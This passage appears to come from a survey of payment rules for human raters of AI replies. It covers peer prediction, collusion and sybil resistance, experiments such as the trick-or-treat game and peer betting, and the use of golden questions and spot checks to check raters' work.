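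The conditions also explain why the rule needs at least four respondents. To reward honesty, "bad" must pay more than "good" at some number of "good" answers among the others, and "good" must pay more than "bad" at some higher number. Neither number can be at the end of the range, or respondents could all agree to give the same answer and have no reason to break the agreement. With three respondents, each has two others, so the possible numbers are 0, 1 and 2, and only 1 is not at an end. With four respondents, the range extends to 3, so "bad" can pay more at 1 and "good" at 2. Jurca and Faltings prove that suitable payments exist for any group of four or more, provided the organiser knows what respondents believe.

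### A cheaper guarantee

The organiser can save money by allowing dishonest agreements to remain stable, as long as they pay less than honesty. Honesty is then Pareto-optimal among the equilibria, meaning that no other equilibrium makes some respondents better off without making others worse off. In the plumber example, the payments for matching all but one fall to $4.52 for "bad" and $1.26 for "good". Honest customers earn $1.30 on average, and unanimity can now pay just under that.

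The table compares this with the stronger guarantee and with the cheapest payments that don't guard against collusion, using four respondents in each case. The truth-telling margin is $1 in the plumber example and 10 cents in the reply poll.

| What the payments achieve | Plumber: payments | Plumber: average fee | Reply poll: payments | Reply poll: average fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty pays if others are honest | $3.27 for unanimous "bad", $1.55 for unanimous "good" | $1.15 | $2.75 for unanimous "no", $0.59 for unanimous "yes" | $0.23 |
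| Honesty also pays more than agreeing on one answer | $4.52 and $1.26 for all but one, $1.30 for unanimity | $1.30 | $1.54 and $0.65 for all but one, $0.43 for unanimity | $0.43 |
| Honesty is the only equilibrium in which everyone follows the same fixed strategy | $12.37 and $6.29 for all but one | $1.82 | $2.44 and $1.48 for all but one | $0.60 |

Protection against collusion costs relatively more in the reply poll because approvers and objectors differ most in how likely they think unanimity is. An approver sees a 38% chance that the other three will all say yes, and an objector sees a 25% chance. Both see a 38% chance that exactly two will say yes. An organiser who stops rewarding unanimity therefore loses the best evidence of what respondents think and has to offer larger payments to compensate.

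Honest respondents also go unpaid more often, earning nothing on about two replies in three under the strongest payments for the reply poll. The calculations assume that people care only about their average fee, an assumption Zhang and colleagues criticise.

Another weakness of the cheaper guarantee is that honest respondents earn only a fraction of a cent more than colluders, who don't have to read anything. The organiser can widen this gap by lowering the payment for unanimity, but must then raise the other payments. In the reply poll, every 10 cents taken off the payment for unanimity adds 4 cents to the average fee.

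### Agreements that still pay

Jurca and Faltings consider only fixed strategies, because they think people are unlikely to answer at random in practice. But someone could easily post instructions on a forum to say "yes" at random five times in eight. Under the strongest payments for the reply poll, respondents who all did this would earn about 65 cents each, 5 cents more than honest respondents. The strategy is also nearly stable, because "yes" and "no" pay almost the same when everyone follows it. In the plumber example, the best-balanced random strategy earns $2.80, compared with $1.82 for honest answers.

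The cheaper payments work better against random answers. In the reply poll, a stable random strategy earns about 40 cents under them, 3 cents less than honest answers, although it also saves the effort of reading. An organiser who worries about random answers might therefore prefer the cheaper payments, even though their guarantee looks weaker. Random answers would also give every reply about the same approval rating, which the organiser could notice over many replies.

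Respondents can also collude by agreeing on who gives which answer. If three say "no" and one says "yes", each of the three matches two of the other three respondents and earns $2.44 under the strongest payments, while the fourth earns only the token amount. If they take turns being the fourth, each averages $1.83 per reply, three times the fee for an honest reply.

Jurca and Faltings suggest paying the token amount when all respondents agree, instead of to one who contradicts the rest. The only respondent answering "yes" would then gain slightly by switching to "no", which would end the arrangement. With four respondents, the only equilibria in fixed strategies are honesty, unanimous "yes" and unanimous "no", and both unanimous answers pay almost nothing. But people who rate many replies together have a reason to accept being the lone "yes" on one reply, because they can expect to earn more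 on the next three. Jurca and Faltings prove that when respondents can assign different answers in advance, no payment rule makes honesty the only equilibrium. The organiser can make this rotation harder by forming a new group at random for every reply.

### When only some respondents collude

A payment rule that makes collusion unprofitable for all respondents together may still reward a smaller coalition. Under the strongest payments for the reply poll, a respondent who always says "no" earns 53 cents on average if the other three are honest, which is less than the honest fee of 60 cents. With one partner who does the same, each earns 98 cents, and with two partners, each earns $1.63. If all four always say "no", they earn nothing.

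Jurca and Faltings appear to be mistaken in claiming that one honest respondent among the four is enough to make honesty the only equilibrium for the other three. In the plumber example, three colluders who always say "bad" each earn $12.37 whenever the honest customer says "good", or about $9.28 on average. None of them can gain by saying "good", because at most one other person says it. The paper's argument relies on the fourth customer lying too once that pays more, but it also assumes that this customer is always honest.

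The organiser can avoid the problem by adding conditions for partial coalitions to the linear programme. If all colluders follow the same strategy, the programme had a solution in every problem that Jurca and Faltings tried, and they conjecture that it always does. A stricter condition requires honesty to be best for each colluder whatever the other colluders do. Payments can sometimes achieve this for coalitions of up to half the respondents. For two colluders among four customers, they are:

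- $1.58 for "bad" if none of the others says "good", and $3.58 if one does;
- $2.20 for "good" if two of the others say "good", and $0.94 if all three do.

The average fee is $1.25, 10 cents more than without any protection against collusion. Jurca and Faltings repeated the calculation for 5,000 randomly generated problems with 5 to 25 respondents. On average, this protection cost almost nothing when colluders made up less than a third of respondents. Beyond a third, the cost rose so steeply that they call most of the payments impractical. In more than 95% of problems, some set of payments could resist a coalition of half the respondents.

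These averages may be too optimistic for AI feedback. The random problems included products that satisfy almost everyone and products that satisfy almost no one, so a customer's own experience probably revealed more about other people's than a rater's own opinion does in the reply poll. There, protecting against two colluders among four raters raises the average fee from 23 cents to $1.97. The organiser must pay $9.20 for a "yes" when the other three say "no", and $7.30 for a "no" when exactly one of the others says "yes". Four raters who took turns being the lone "yes" would average $7.78 each, so the protection against two colluders gives all four a strong incentive to collude.

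Someone who controls several accounts, known as sybils, is harder to deter because they care only about the accounts' combined income. The organiser must make that income highest when the answers match the opinions behind them. With six reports on the plumber, the average fee rises to about $4.95 if one person controls three of the accounts, and to about $1,785 if they control five. Jurca and Faltings prove that such payments exist as long as one report is honest, but in their simulations the cost grew steeply once one person held more than half the accounts.

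Their model also assumes that each account represents a separate opinion. This is true of a labour supplier that collects its raters' opinions and decides what they should all report, but not of one person who reads a reply once and answers from five accounts, because even honest reports would then count the same opinion five times.

### Collusion in a poll with a public running result

The poll that publishes its running result has some built-in protection against collusion. If the share of yes answers so far is R, the organiser pays c × (1 − R) for matching on "yes" and c × R for matching on "no". When everyone says "no", R falls, and so does the prize for "no". In their 2008 paper, Jurca and Faltings argue that this eventually makes giving the same answer as everyone else less profitable than answering honestly.

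The prize may take a while to fall below the honest fee of 50 cents. Suppose c is $2, and 65 of the first 100 answers are yes. If everyone then says "no", the prize starts at $1.30 and doesn't fall below the fee until another 160 people have answered. By then the public result is 25% yes.

Respondents can also keep the poll's result unchanged by answering at random, saying "yes" about as often as earlier respondents did. Jurca and Faltings show that this is an equilibrium and describe it as less profitable than honesty. In a long poll, however, random answers pay almost as much as honest ones and take no effort.

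For partial coalitions, they calculate how many colluders it takes before lying pays. Suppose a share γ of respondents always says "no". An approver who expects a share p of honest answers to be yes can join them and match every colluder, as well as the honest respondents who say no. The expected fee is

c × R × [γ + (1 − γ) × (1 − p)].

Jurca and Faltings compare this with c × (1 − R) × p, the expected fee for an honest "yes". Setting the two equal and solving for γ shows that lying pays once

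γ > (p − R) / (R × p).

For an objector who expects a share q of yes answers and considers joining a coalition that always says "yes", the condition is

γ > (R − q) / [(1 − R) × (1 − q)].

In the reply poll, p is 70% and q is 60%. With a public result of 65%, the thresholds are about 11% for approvers and 36% for objectors. But the formulas assume that the organiser never scores an honest answer against a colluder's. If this can happen, an honest approver expects only (1 − γ) × c × (1 − R) × p, and the thresholds fall to about 7% and 12.5%. These match the thresholds for the cheapest peer-prediction payments, because both schemes offer the same prizes when R is 65%.

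The thresholds fall to zero as the public result approaches what either group expects. They are also low when almost everyone gives the same answer, as people might if a chatbot rarely makes mistakes. Suppose the result is 95% "yes" and both approvers and objectors think it should be higher. A match on "no" then pays $1.90 and a match on "yes" pays 10 cents. Even if every honest person says "yes", colluders gain by saying "no" once they make up more than 0.05/0.95, or about 5%, of respondents.

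Jurca and Faltings suggest a minimum payment. The organiser chooses a fraction b and never lets either prize fall below b × c. If b is 0.2, the lowest prize is 40 cents, and the threshold in this example rises from 5% to 21%.

The minimum has two side effects. First, people who all say "no" can now earn 40 cents for as long as the poll runs, because the prize no longer falls towards zero. Second, when opinion is very one-sided, some people can expect to earn more by answering dishonestly. At a result of 95%, anyone who expects more than 83% of answers to be "yes" is better off saying "yes". This includes an objector who expects 94%, who would have been better off saying "no" under the original prizes. An organiser trying to find the few people who object to a reply would therefore be paying such objectors to hide their opinion.

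None of this stops one person from answering several times. Jurca and Faltings conjecture that no truthful rule of this kind can be proof against sybils (multiple accounts run by one person). They reason that a second answer from the same person should earn nothing, or people would open extra accounts. But two different people must both be able to earn something, or they would have no reason to be honest. An organiser who sees only the answers can't tell the two cases apart.

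This is consistent with Jurca and Faltings' later result on sybils, because the 2009 payments can discourage someone with several accounts from lying but don't make the extra accounts unprofitable. The organiser has to check identities to do that. Jurca and Faltings mention work by Conitzer suggesting that limited checks are enough in many other settings.

### Coalitions that share their earnings

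Later work on blockchains also covers colluders who pay one another. A blockchain is a shared record that many computers maintain without a central authority. Some of its users get paid to verify other people's computations, such as the training of an AI model, and may be tempted to approve them without checking. *It Takes Two* (Zhao, Chen and Zhou, 2024) proposes paying these verifiers by comparing each report with every other report and averaging the scores.

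Their rule gives honest verifiers an expected profit of at least δ and anyone who lies or skips the work an expected loss of at least δ. If no single comparison can pay or cost more than N, one dishonest person among n can change another's average score by at most 2N/(n − 1). Honesty therefore remains the best choice as long as the number of dishonest participants is at most

(δ / 2N) × (n − 1).

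Zhao and colleagues prove that below this limit a coalition can't raise its total income by lying, even if its members pay one another. They call this property side-contract-proofness.

For the reply poll, δ can be at most about 2.4% of N even if reading a reply takes no effort, so the rule tolerates dishonesty by only about 1.2% of the other respondents. To be sure of resisting two colluders, the organiser would need 165 people. This is a worst-case guarantee, and the rule may often work with more colluders. But mistakes about what respondents believe use up the same safety margin, and if the organiser's estimates are off by 1.2 percentage points, none is left to guard against collusion.

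The guarantee also assumes that each colluder relies only on their own observation. If colluders share their observations, any rule that scores people in pairs and favours agreement gives them more for reporting the same thing, even when their observations differ. Zhao and colleagues argue that this may do little harm in a blockchain, because at least one member of the coalition has done the work and is probably right. It does more harm in an opinion poll, because the coalition would suppress its minority's answers. They suggest giving colluders different tasks, or combining the answers in a way that limits a coalition's influence. They leave human feedback for language models to future work.

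*Manipulation-Resistant Oracles via Continuous Peer Prediction* (2026) studies sensors that report numbers and could all exaggerate by the same amount. In a test with eight sensors, every partial coalition lost score by exaggerating, but the loss shrank as the coalition grew and disappeared when all eight took part. The scheme therefore also needs identity checks to prevent one owner from controlling every sensor. Even then, a loss of score deters a coalition only if it exceeds what the coalition gains from the false result.

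Respondents may also collude with whoever they are judging, for example if a chatbot's developer recruits some of its raters. *Incentive-Compatible Recovery from Manipulated Signals, with Applications to Decentralized Physical Infrastructure* (2025) studies networks in which observers report on a source that also reports on itself. It concludes that a strictly truthful rule essentially can't resist collusion between the source and its observers, except under a special condition on what their reports reveal.

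### Choosing the number of respondents, the margin and the budget

An organiser could make these choices in the following order. The figures are for a reply poll in which reading a reply takes each respondent 10 cents' worth of effort.

1. **Estimate what people believe.** The organiser asks a supervised sample whether the replies are acceptable and what they expect others to say. The estimates need to be accurate to well within 5 percentage points, half the gap between what approvers and objectors expect.

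2. **Choose the number of respondents.** Four is the minimum. If two colluders might end up in the same group, six or more would keep them to a third of it or less, where protection was cheap in the simulations. Drawing each group at random from several labour suppliers makes it less likely that colluders will meet. The remaining steps assume that this works and use four respondents.

3. **Set the margin.** Reading changes the answer only for the third of respondents who turn out to object, so the truth-telling margin must be three times the cost of reading, or 30 cents.

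4. **Solve the linear programme.** Unanimity should pay no more than honest respondents earn after subtracting the cost of reading. This gives payments of $4.77 and $2.10 for matching all but one on "no" and "yes", and $1.21 for unanimity. The average fee is $1.31.

5. **Test the payments against other strategies.** Respondents who all say "yes" at random 64% of the time would earn about $1.25, while honest ones keep only $1.21 after the cost of reading. Raising the margin to about 42 cents and solving again removes this advantage and brings the average fee to about $1.85. The organiser should also repeat the test with different beliefs and coalition sizes, because payments designed for one size don't always resist smaller ones.

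6. **Compare the total with the budget.** Four answers now cost about $7.40 per reply. The fee rises in proportion to the cost of reading, and here it is more than 18 times that cost. For a rater who earns $50 an hour, a minute of reading is worth 83 cents, so the organiser would have to pay about $15 per answer. At that price, it would be cheaper to pay the rater by the hour and spend some of the savings on checking the work.

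## How paid respondents behaved in experiments

All these prices are based on the assumption that respondents work out which answer pays best and then give it. Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014), in *Trick or Treat*, tested this with several of Jurca and Faltings's payments, including two designed to resist collusion. They recruited 3,533 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and 1,988 of them played in the main experiment. Many groups coordinated when that paid more than honesty. Few did otherwise, but players still weren't honest. Most people who earned a flat fee told the truth.

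### The trick-or-treat game

Players read a story about children collecting sweets at Halloween. The children visit a house that is equally likely to be one of two types. M&M's make up 20% of the sweets at one type and 70% at the other, and the rest are gummy bears. Each child secretly receives one sweet from the house. A clown then asks each child what they got and pays them according to what they all claim. The sweet represents a rater's private opinion, and the house represents the chatbot reply that all the raters judge.

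A player who gets M&M's should expect 59% of the others to have M&M's, while a player who gets gummy bears should expect only 34% to have M&M's. This 25-point gap is much wider than the 10-point gap in the reply poll, which makes it easier to reward honesty.

Players worked through an 11-page tutorial, passed a quiz, and played 20 or 30 rounds with the same two or three strangers. They couldn't talk, but they could see how many of the others had claimed each sweet in earlier rounds. Each earned $1.00 for taking part, plus a bonus of 10 cents to $1.50, equal to their average reward per round. According to the instructions, players could claim either sweet and the clown could not check.

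In two versions of the game, groups of three played 20 rounds, and each player's reward depended on one other player's claim.

| Payments | Both claim M&M's | Both claim gummy bears | Player claims M&M's, other claims gummy bears | Player claims gummy bears, other claims M&M's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal prizes | $1.50 | $1.20 | $0.10 | $0.30 |
| Equal prizes | $1.50 | $1.50 | $0.10 | $0.10 |

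In two other versions, groups of four played, and the reward depended on how many of the other three claimed M&M's.

| Payments | Player's claim | None of the others | One | Two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable unanimity (20 rounds) | M&M's | $0.90 | $0.10 | $1.50 | $0.80 |
| | Gummy bears | $0.80 | $1.50 | $0.10 | $0.90 |
| Poorly paid unanimity (30 rounds) | M&M's | $0.10 | $0.10 | $1.50 | $0.15 |
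| | Gummy bears | $0.15 | $0.90 | $0.15 | $0.10 |

With unstable unanimity, anyone who breaks a unanimous agreement earns 90 cents instead of 80. Players can still profit from a three-to-one split, which pays three of them $1.50 and the fourth 90 cents. With poorly paid unanimity, players who all agree earn only 15 cents each, while honest players average 50 cents.

For comparison, another 411 people played alone for 20 rounds and earned 90 cents a round whatever they claimed.

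### Working out what players were trying to do

A player who gets M&M's and claims M&M's may be honest, or may claim M&M's every time. Gao and colleagues therefore inferred strategies from each player's whole series of claims. They used a hidden Markov model, a statistical model that here treats the player's strategy as an unobserved state that changes over time and affects the claims.

In the model, a strategy consists of two numbers: the chance that a player claims M&M's after getting M&M's, and the chance after getting gummy bears. An honest player has 100% and 0%, and one who always claims M&M's has 100% and 100%. Each player starts with one of four strategies and has a fixed chance of switching to another after each round. A computer searched for the four strategies and the switching chances that best explained the recorded claims, then worked out each player's most likely sequence of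 strategies. A group counted as having reached an equilibrium when all its members' strategies matched that equilibrium.

The researchers didn't program the computer to look for honesty, but with unequal prizes it found a strategy with 99% and 4%. In the model, players switch at random, which is a weakness because people learning to coordinate react to one another. However, Gao and colleagues got almost the same results for fixed strategies from a simpler check of whether players' claims fitted an equilibrium until the end of the game.

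### Coordination, confusion and honesty

| Payments | Groups that reached an uninformative equilibrium | Groups in which everyone became honest | Average reward per round | Expected reward if everyone is honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal prizes | 46% on M&M's | 5% at most | $1.13 | $0.91 |
| Equal prizes | 36% on gummy bears | Under 4% | $1.05 | $0.98 |
| Unstable unanimity | Under 5% on a three-to-one split; 11% on random claims | None | $0.87 | $0.91 |
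| Poorly paid unanimity | Under 2% on M&M's | None | $0.57 | $0.50 |

With unequal prizes, the share of groups in which everyone claimed M&M's rose from 8% at the start to 46%. About a third of players always claimed M&M's, and another third switched to doing so during the game. The players who always claimed M&M's gave the others a financial reason to do the same. A player with gummy bears expects to earn 33 cents more by telling the truth if everyone else is honest, but 18 cents more by lying if a third of the others always claim M&M's.

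Gao and colleagues hoped that equal prizes would make it harder for players to settle on one answer, but 36% of groups settled on gummy bears. Players were slightly more likely to get gummy bears (55%) than M&M's, and some wrote afterwards that this was why they had coordinated on gummy bears. It also takes fewer people to start a shift toward gummy bears than toward M&M's. A player with M&M's does better by lying once more than 15% of the others always claim gummy bears, while a player with gummy bears gains by lying only if about 25% always claim M&M's.

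The payments that made unanimity unstable prevented most of this coordination, but more than half of players used a strategy close to tossing a coin. They may not have understood the payment table. The reward for honesty was reasonably large, since it paid about 17 cents more than lying if the others were honest.

The small reward for telling the truth made this experiment a weaker test of honesty. A player with gummy bears gains only about 2 cents by being honest when everyone else is. If just one of the other three players always claims M&M's, lying pays about 8 cents more. By the end, 26% of players always claimed M&M's, so many of those who lied about their gummy bears may have done so because it paid more. An organiser could avoid this problem by setting payments so that honesty earns a larger advantage over lying.

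Counting honest groups exaggerates the failure, because one dishonest member disqualifies a group. But the results for individual players are also poor. About 15% were honest throughout with unequal prizes, 20% with unstable unanimity and 16% with poorly paid unanimity, compared with two thirds under the flat fee.

### How far the result applies to raters

The flat fee had an advantage in this game because honesty took no effort. Players saw their sweet on the screen and only had to report it. A rater has to read a chatbot's reply and form an opinion, and a flat fee gives them no financial reason to do so. Gao and colleagues suggest that peer-based payments may be better suited to tasks where honesty takes much more work than strategic answering.

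The comparison also changed several things at once. People on the flat fee had no partners, no payment table and no past claims to react to. If groups had played together for a flat fee, the experiment would have shown more clearly how much of the dishonesty came from the payments. The researchers also ran the versions one after another instead of assigning people at random, so the players may have differed between versions.

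Participants learned to coordinate more easily because they played many rounds with the same people and saw their claims. A poll organiser can hide other respondents' answers and form new groups for every reply, but raters may still be able to talk to one another. Gao and colleagues watched workers' online forums to discourage discussion of the game, which may be difficult with thousands of raters.

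The instructions also made lying seem acceptable, because Mechanical Turk workers often worry that a wrong answer will cost them their pay and the researchers wanted to remove that fear. Real raters might be more reluctant to lie. But the instructions can't explain the whole difference in lying between the payment schemes, since people paid a flat fee got the same instructions and most of them didn't lie.

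### Telling people that honesty pays

Several studies found that people became more honest when researchers said they were using the Bayesian truth serum, which rewards answers that are more common than respondents predict. Most of these researchers told participants that honest answers would score best, or that an algorithm could detect the truth, without explaining the formula. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024), a review of more than 25 payment rules, calls this the intimidation method. Studies that use it show how people respond to the announcement, but not whether the payment rule would make them honest if they understood it.

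John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices With Incentives for Truth Telling*, surveyed over 2,000 psychologists anonymously about their own research. They told one group that the scoring rule rewarded truthful answers, and gave that group a link to the paper that introduced the rule. Because the survey was anonymous, they paid the rewards to charity. This group admitted to more questionable practices than the control group, especially practices that respondents found hard to defend. Psychologists have little reason to confess to things they haven't done, so the extra admissions probably reflect more honesty.

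Lehmann calls the increase slight and points out a problem with the survey's design. The formula rewards honesty only if other respondents are honest too, but the survey also asked people to estimate how many offenders would admit what they had done, which suggests that the researchers expected some to lie.

Frank, Cebrian and colleagues (2017) ran a much larger test in *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*. They asked 3,854 Mechanical Turk workers to flip a coin five times and paid them a cent for every "heads" they reported. Honest workers would report about 50% tails on average, but the control group reported 43%. Workers who were told that an algorithm would score their truthfulness, and that the top third would get a 50-cent bonus, reported 47%. This scheme therefore removed a little over half of the apparent cheating. Raising the control group's pay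 to match did not make its workers more honest.

The truth serum's formula is unlikely to explain this result. The formula relies on people's answers being evidence about what others will answer, but one person's coin flip is no evidence about anyone else's. Workers also didn't know how the algorithm calculated their scores. If they believed the warning, the chance of losing a 50-cent bonus was a good reason not to lie, since lying about all five flips could gain them at most 5 cents.

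The most relevant of these studies for AI feedback is a content-rating experiment in which Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011) compared several financial and social incentives. According to Lehmann, people told that honesty would pay were more accurate than those paid by a proper scoring rule, and the difference was highly significant. This suggests that the announcement can improve judgements as well as confessions, but it doesn't show that participants responded to the truth serum's actual payments.

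Other results vary. Lehmann describes an experiment by Weaver and Prelec (2013) in which people gave away 44% of their earnings when the donation was real. When it was hypothetical, they said they would give 77%, and the announcement reduced this to 47%. In a study by Barrage and Lee (2010), 40% of students voted for a real donation to a public good and 81% for a hypothetical one. The announcement reduced the hypothetical vote only to 66%, about as much as warning students that people tend to exaggerate their generosity. Baillon, Bleichrodt and Granic (2022) found no effect on answers about health, well-being and language knowledge.

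An organiser could make the same announcement to people who rate AI replies. It is cheap and often seems to help a little. But the claim that honesty always pays best is not strictly true, because whether it does depends on what other respondents do. Raters who answer hundreds of questions and watch their earnings may notice this. Lehmann warns that overuse could make people distrust researchers' instructions, and calls for more discussion of whether the method is ethical.

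### Letting people see or learn the payoffs

Frank and colleagues had 3,007 workers roll dice and report the results, and paid them more for higher numbers. One group saw a truth-serum score next to each possible answer, another was told only about the scoring algorithm, and a control group was told nothing. Both informed groups were more honest than the control group. The group that saw scores reported the most honest-looking results, but its difference from the group told only about the algorithm was not statistically significant.

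Weaver and Prelec tested learning more directly. They asked people which names they recognised from a list that included invented ones. In one experiment, they did not tell participants that honesty would pay, but showed them their scores after each question. Participants claimed to recognise fewer invented names as the survey went on. Lehmann considers this weak evidence that the truth serum itself encouraged honesty.

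*Peer betting to elicit unverifiable information* (Baillon, Peker and van der Zee, 2025) provides the best evidence on a fully explained payment. The organiser announces what share of yes answers to expect. People who say yes earn money if the actual share is higher and lose money if it is lower. The reverse holds for people who say no. In the reply poll, the expected share would be 67%. If each percentage point is worth a cent, an approver expects to gain about 3 cents by saying yes, and an objector about 7 cents by saying no. Each would expect to lose as much by lying as they would gain by answering truthfully.

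In the first experiment, 210 students guessed which of two boxes of coloured balls a virtual coin flip had selected. Before each guess, they could see a ball from the selected box by counting the zeros in a grid of numbers. One group earned a flat £3.25. Another gained 20 pence for each right guess and lost 20 pence for each wrong one. The peer-betting group gained or lost money according to how many of the others chose the same box. Compared with the flat fee, peer betting raised the share of tasks in which people did the counting by 14 to 16 percentage points, and payment for correct guesses raised it by 23 points. The effect of peer betting could plausibly be as small as 5 points or as large as 27.

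Under all three payment schemes, people who had seen a ball usually chose the box it pointed to. Peer betting made people work more, but there was little dishonesty for it to correct. This fits the trick-or-treat results, where most people on a flat fee were honest when honesty took no effort. The experiment suggests that peer-based payments could improve AI feedback by getting more raters to read the replies.

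Baillon and colleagues then surveyed 692 students in the United Kingdom over three weeks in 2020. They asked whether the students had been in situations that broke Covid-19 guidance, such as standing too close to someone in a queue. The expected share for each bet was the share who had admitted to the situation the week before. Peer betting raised admissions by 8 to 11 percentage points compared with a flat fee. Showing the previous week's share without the bets had no significant effect, so seeing the number probably didn't cause the increase by itself.

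This second result is less secure. The survey had two versions, one asking whether something had happened at least once and the other at least twice. The researchers concentrated on the "at least once" version after seeing a possible difference only there. Betting could also have encouraged false admissions. In the first week of betting, the expected shares came from a survey that paid a flat fee. Anyone who thought the bets would make other people more honest could profit by saying the situation had happened to them, whether or not it had.

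Neither experiment tested whether people would coordinate. Peer betting cancels all payments if everyone gives the same answer, but this doesn't stop a smaller coalition. If half the respondents in the reply poll always said yes and the others were honest, the expected share of yes answers would rise from 67% to 83%. Each colluder would then expect to earn about 17 cents without reading the reply, compared with an average of 4 cents per respondent when everyone is honest.

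Lehmann also covers two studies of the peer truth serum, which pays more for matching on rare answers. Radanovic, Faltings and Jurca (2016) used it when students in a real class graded one another's work, and Timko and colleagues (2023) used it to collect online workers' reports about themselves. Both teams explained only its basic features to participants and found a small but significant improvement in data quality. These studies are closer to paid rating than the games with sweets and boxes, although it is unclear how well participants understood the payments.

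Paying people to predict others' answers can also work well when the others are known experts. Karger and colleagues (2021) gave 1,284 people ten forecasting tasks and told one group that they would earn most by predicting the forecasts of a team of proven forecasters. This group was more accurate than people on a flat fee and not significantly less accurate than people whose pay depended on the real outcome. But participants probably saw the experts' forecasts as a good guide to the truth, so Lehmann doubts that the result would hold if they had to predict the forecasts of people no more skilled than themselves.

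### Why the evidence remains weak

Lehmann concludes that the evidence for these payment rules is too limited and weak to recommend using them in science, policy or business, mainly because the rules are complex. Researchers can't test how people respond to a rule's incentives if they can't explain the rule to participants, and the rules with the best theoretical guarantees tend to be the hardest to explain. Simpler rules such as peer betting may be easier to test, even if they offer weaker guarantees.

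Many researchers, including Frank and colleagues, also pay a fixed bonus to the top scorers instead of paying participants in proportion to their scores. Lehmann, citing Witkowski and colleagues (2023), warns that such a bonus distorts a rule's incentives, so honesty may no longer be the best strategy. An experiment with such a bonus can therefore fail even if the original rule works, or succeed for reasons unrelated to the rule.

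Some participants also know too little for any payment to make their answers more accurate. Mandal and colleagues (2020) compared several ways of paying forecasters and found no significant differences, but all their groups did worse than random guessing. Other researchers calculate peer-based scores for forecasts that people made under a different payment rule. This shows whether the scores identify good forecasters, but not whether people would make the same forecasts if their pay depended on those scores.

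Lehmann argues that researchers should compare these rules with simply asking people for their opinion, since most organisers would otherwise do that. Simply asking can work as well or better. In the trick-or-treat game, players paid a flat fee were honest far more often than those paid under such a rule, and in the health and well-being survey, the truth serum made no difference.

None of the experiments described here asked people to judge AI outputs. A developer could test peer-based payments by randomly assigning some raters to them and others to a flat fee with the same average pay. The test should run long enough for raters to learn what pays, because the share of groups claiming M&M's rose almost sixfold in 20 rounds. To measure success, the developer would need to compare both groups' answers with those of people it trusts to have read the replies. Agreement between raters would be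 a misleading measure, because coordination also raises it.

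## Checking a share of the answers against trusted judgements

An organiser can ask a few trusted people, such as its own staff, to judge a small share of the AI replies, and pay raters a bonus for matching those judgements. It then doesn't have to rely on what raters think of one another's answers. The organiser can get the trusted judgements in advance and hide the judged replies, called golden questions, among the others. Or it can run spot checks by picking some of a rater's answers at random afterwards and getting a trusted judgement on those replies. Either way, raters don't know which answers will be checked, so they have a reason to take care over all of them.

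### Setting the bonus

Suppose careful reading costs a rater 10 cents' worth of effort and raises the chance of matching the trusted judgement from 50% to 90%. If the organiser checks 5% of answers, reading a reply raises the chance of a bonus on it by 0.05 × 0.40, or 2 percentage points. The bonus must therefore be at least $5, because 2% of $5 is 10 cents. In general,

bonus ≥ cost of reading / (share checked × gain in accuracy).

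With a $5 bonus, careful raters earn 0.05 × 0.90 × $5 = 22.5 cents per reply on average. If the organiser checks half as many answers and doubles the bonus, this average stays the same. The organiser then needs fewer trusted judgements, but raters' pay depends more on luck. Even with 5% of answers checked, a careful rater has about a 40% chance of earning no bonus on 20 replies. *Spot Check Equivalence* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that very few checks would be enough if the organiser could punish bad answers harshly, but that in most real projects pay can't fall below zero.

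An organiser who uses golden questions could proceed as follows:

1. **Choose the items.** Almost all careful raters should agree on the answer. About half the answers should be "yes", because if 70% were, someone who always said "yes" would be right 70% of the time and the bonus would have to double to $10.
2. **Hide them.** They should look like the other replies and appear at random positions. In a batch of 100 replies, a rater who could recognise the five golden questions would spend 50 cents' worth of effort on them, earn $22.50 on average and click through the other 95.
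3. **Set the check rate and the bonus.** The organiser should pay somewhat more than the minimum, since reading costs some raters more than others.
4. **Replace items that leak.** A rater who judges 1,000 replies a week sees 50 golden questions, so a stock of 100 lasts two weeks before they start to repeat. If raters do much better on old golden questions than on new ones, they have probably learned to recognise them.

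Spot checks can't leak in this way, but each one needs a new trusted judgement, whereas thousands of raters can answer the same golden question.

### Golden questions for training data

Liu and colleagues proposed golden questions to reduce the careless answers that flat fees encourage. In their model, the developer offers base pay plus a bonus for passing a test of *n* golden questions. They assume that raters dislike risk. If raters didn't, one question would be enough, for the same reason that the check rate doesn't affect the average bonus above.

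With more questions, the developer can measure effort more accurately, but raters adjust to the test. Suppose the pass mark is 80 out of 100. A rater who reads everything and is right 90% of the time is almost certain to pass, but one who skips a tenth of the replies still passes about 96% of the time. To stop raters from skipping replies, the developer has to move the pass mark close to the accuracy it wants, and then some deserving raters fail. Liu and colleagues prove that under the best such test, a deserving rater's chance of failing shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of questions. Going from 10 questions to 100 makes that chance about 4.5 times smaller. If raters always made the same effort, the chance would shrink exponentially.

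The developer could instead pay for each correct golden question. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, prove that the loss from not being able to observe effort then falls in proportion to 1/n, and that no other kind of contract makes it fall faster. But paying per question gives the developer less control over how much effort raters make.

Liu and colleagues use an existing reward model to find golden questions among pairs of replies. They select the pairs where the model is most certain which reply people would choose, and suggest that human experts then filter them. They recommend a few dozen to a hundred questions, because raters can attack a system that has too few. They tested the method on six datasets, keeping only the most certain tenth of pairs. In most of the datasets, the reply the model scored higher matched the recorded preference more than 90% of the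 time. The recorded preferences in one dataset, UltraFeedback, came from GPT-4, so agreement there is little evidence that the model can predict people's choices.

They also ran an experiment with 90 people on Prolific, a website that recruits research participants. Each person chose the safer reply in nine pairs, two of which were golden questions. Everyone received £1, plus 50p for getting both golden questions right. In one pair, a user wanted to make an ex feel bad through social media. One reply discouraged this and the other suggested posting hurtful comments. Half the participants saw such questions unaltered. The other half saw them with an added instruction such as "please select Response 2 to get the bonus", a common attention check in surveys.

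| Golden questions | Accuracy on the other seven pairs: people who passed | People who failed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| With an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The unaltered questions seem to separate careful raters from careless ones better, but with 45 people in each group and seven scored answers per person, the difference between 11 and 7 points could easily be chance. The experiment also had no group without golden questions, so it doesn't show whether the bonus made anyone more careful.

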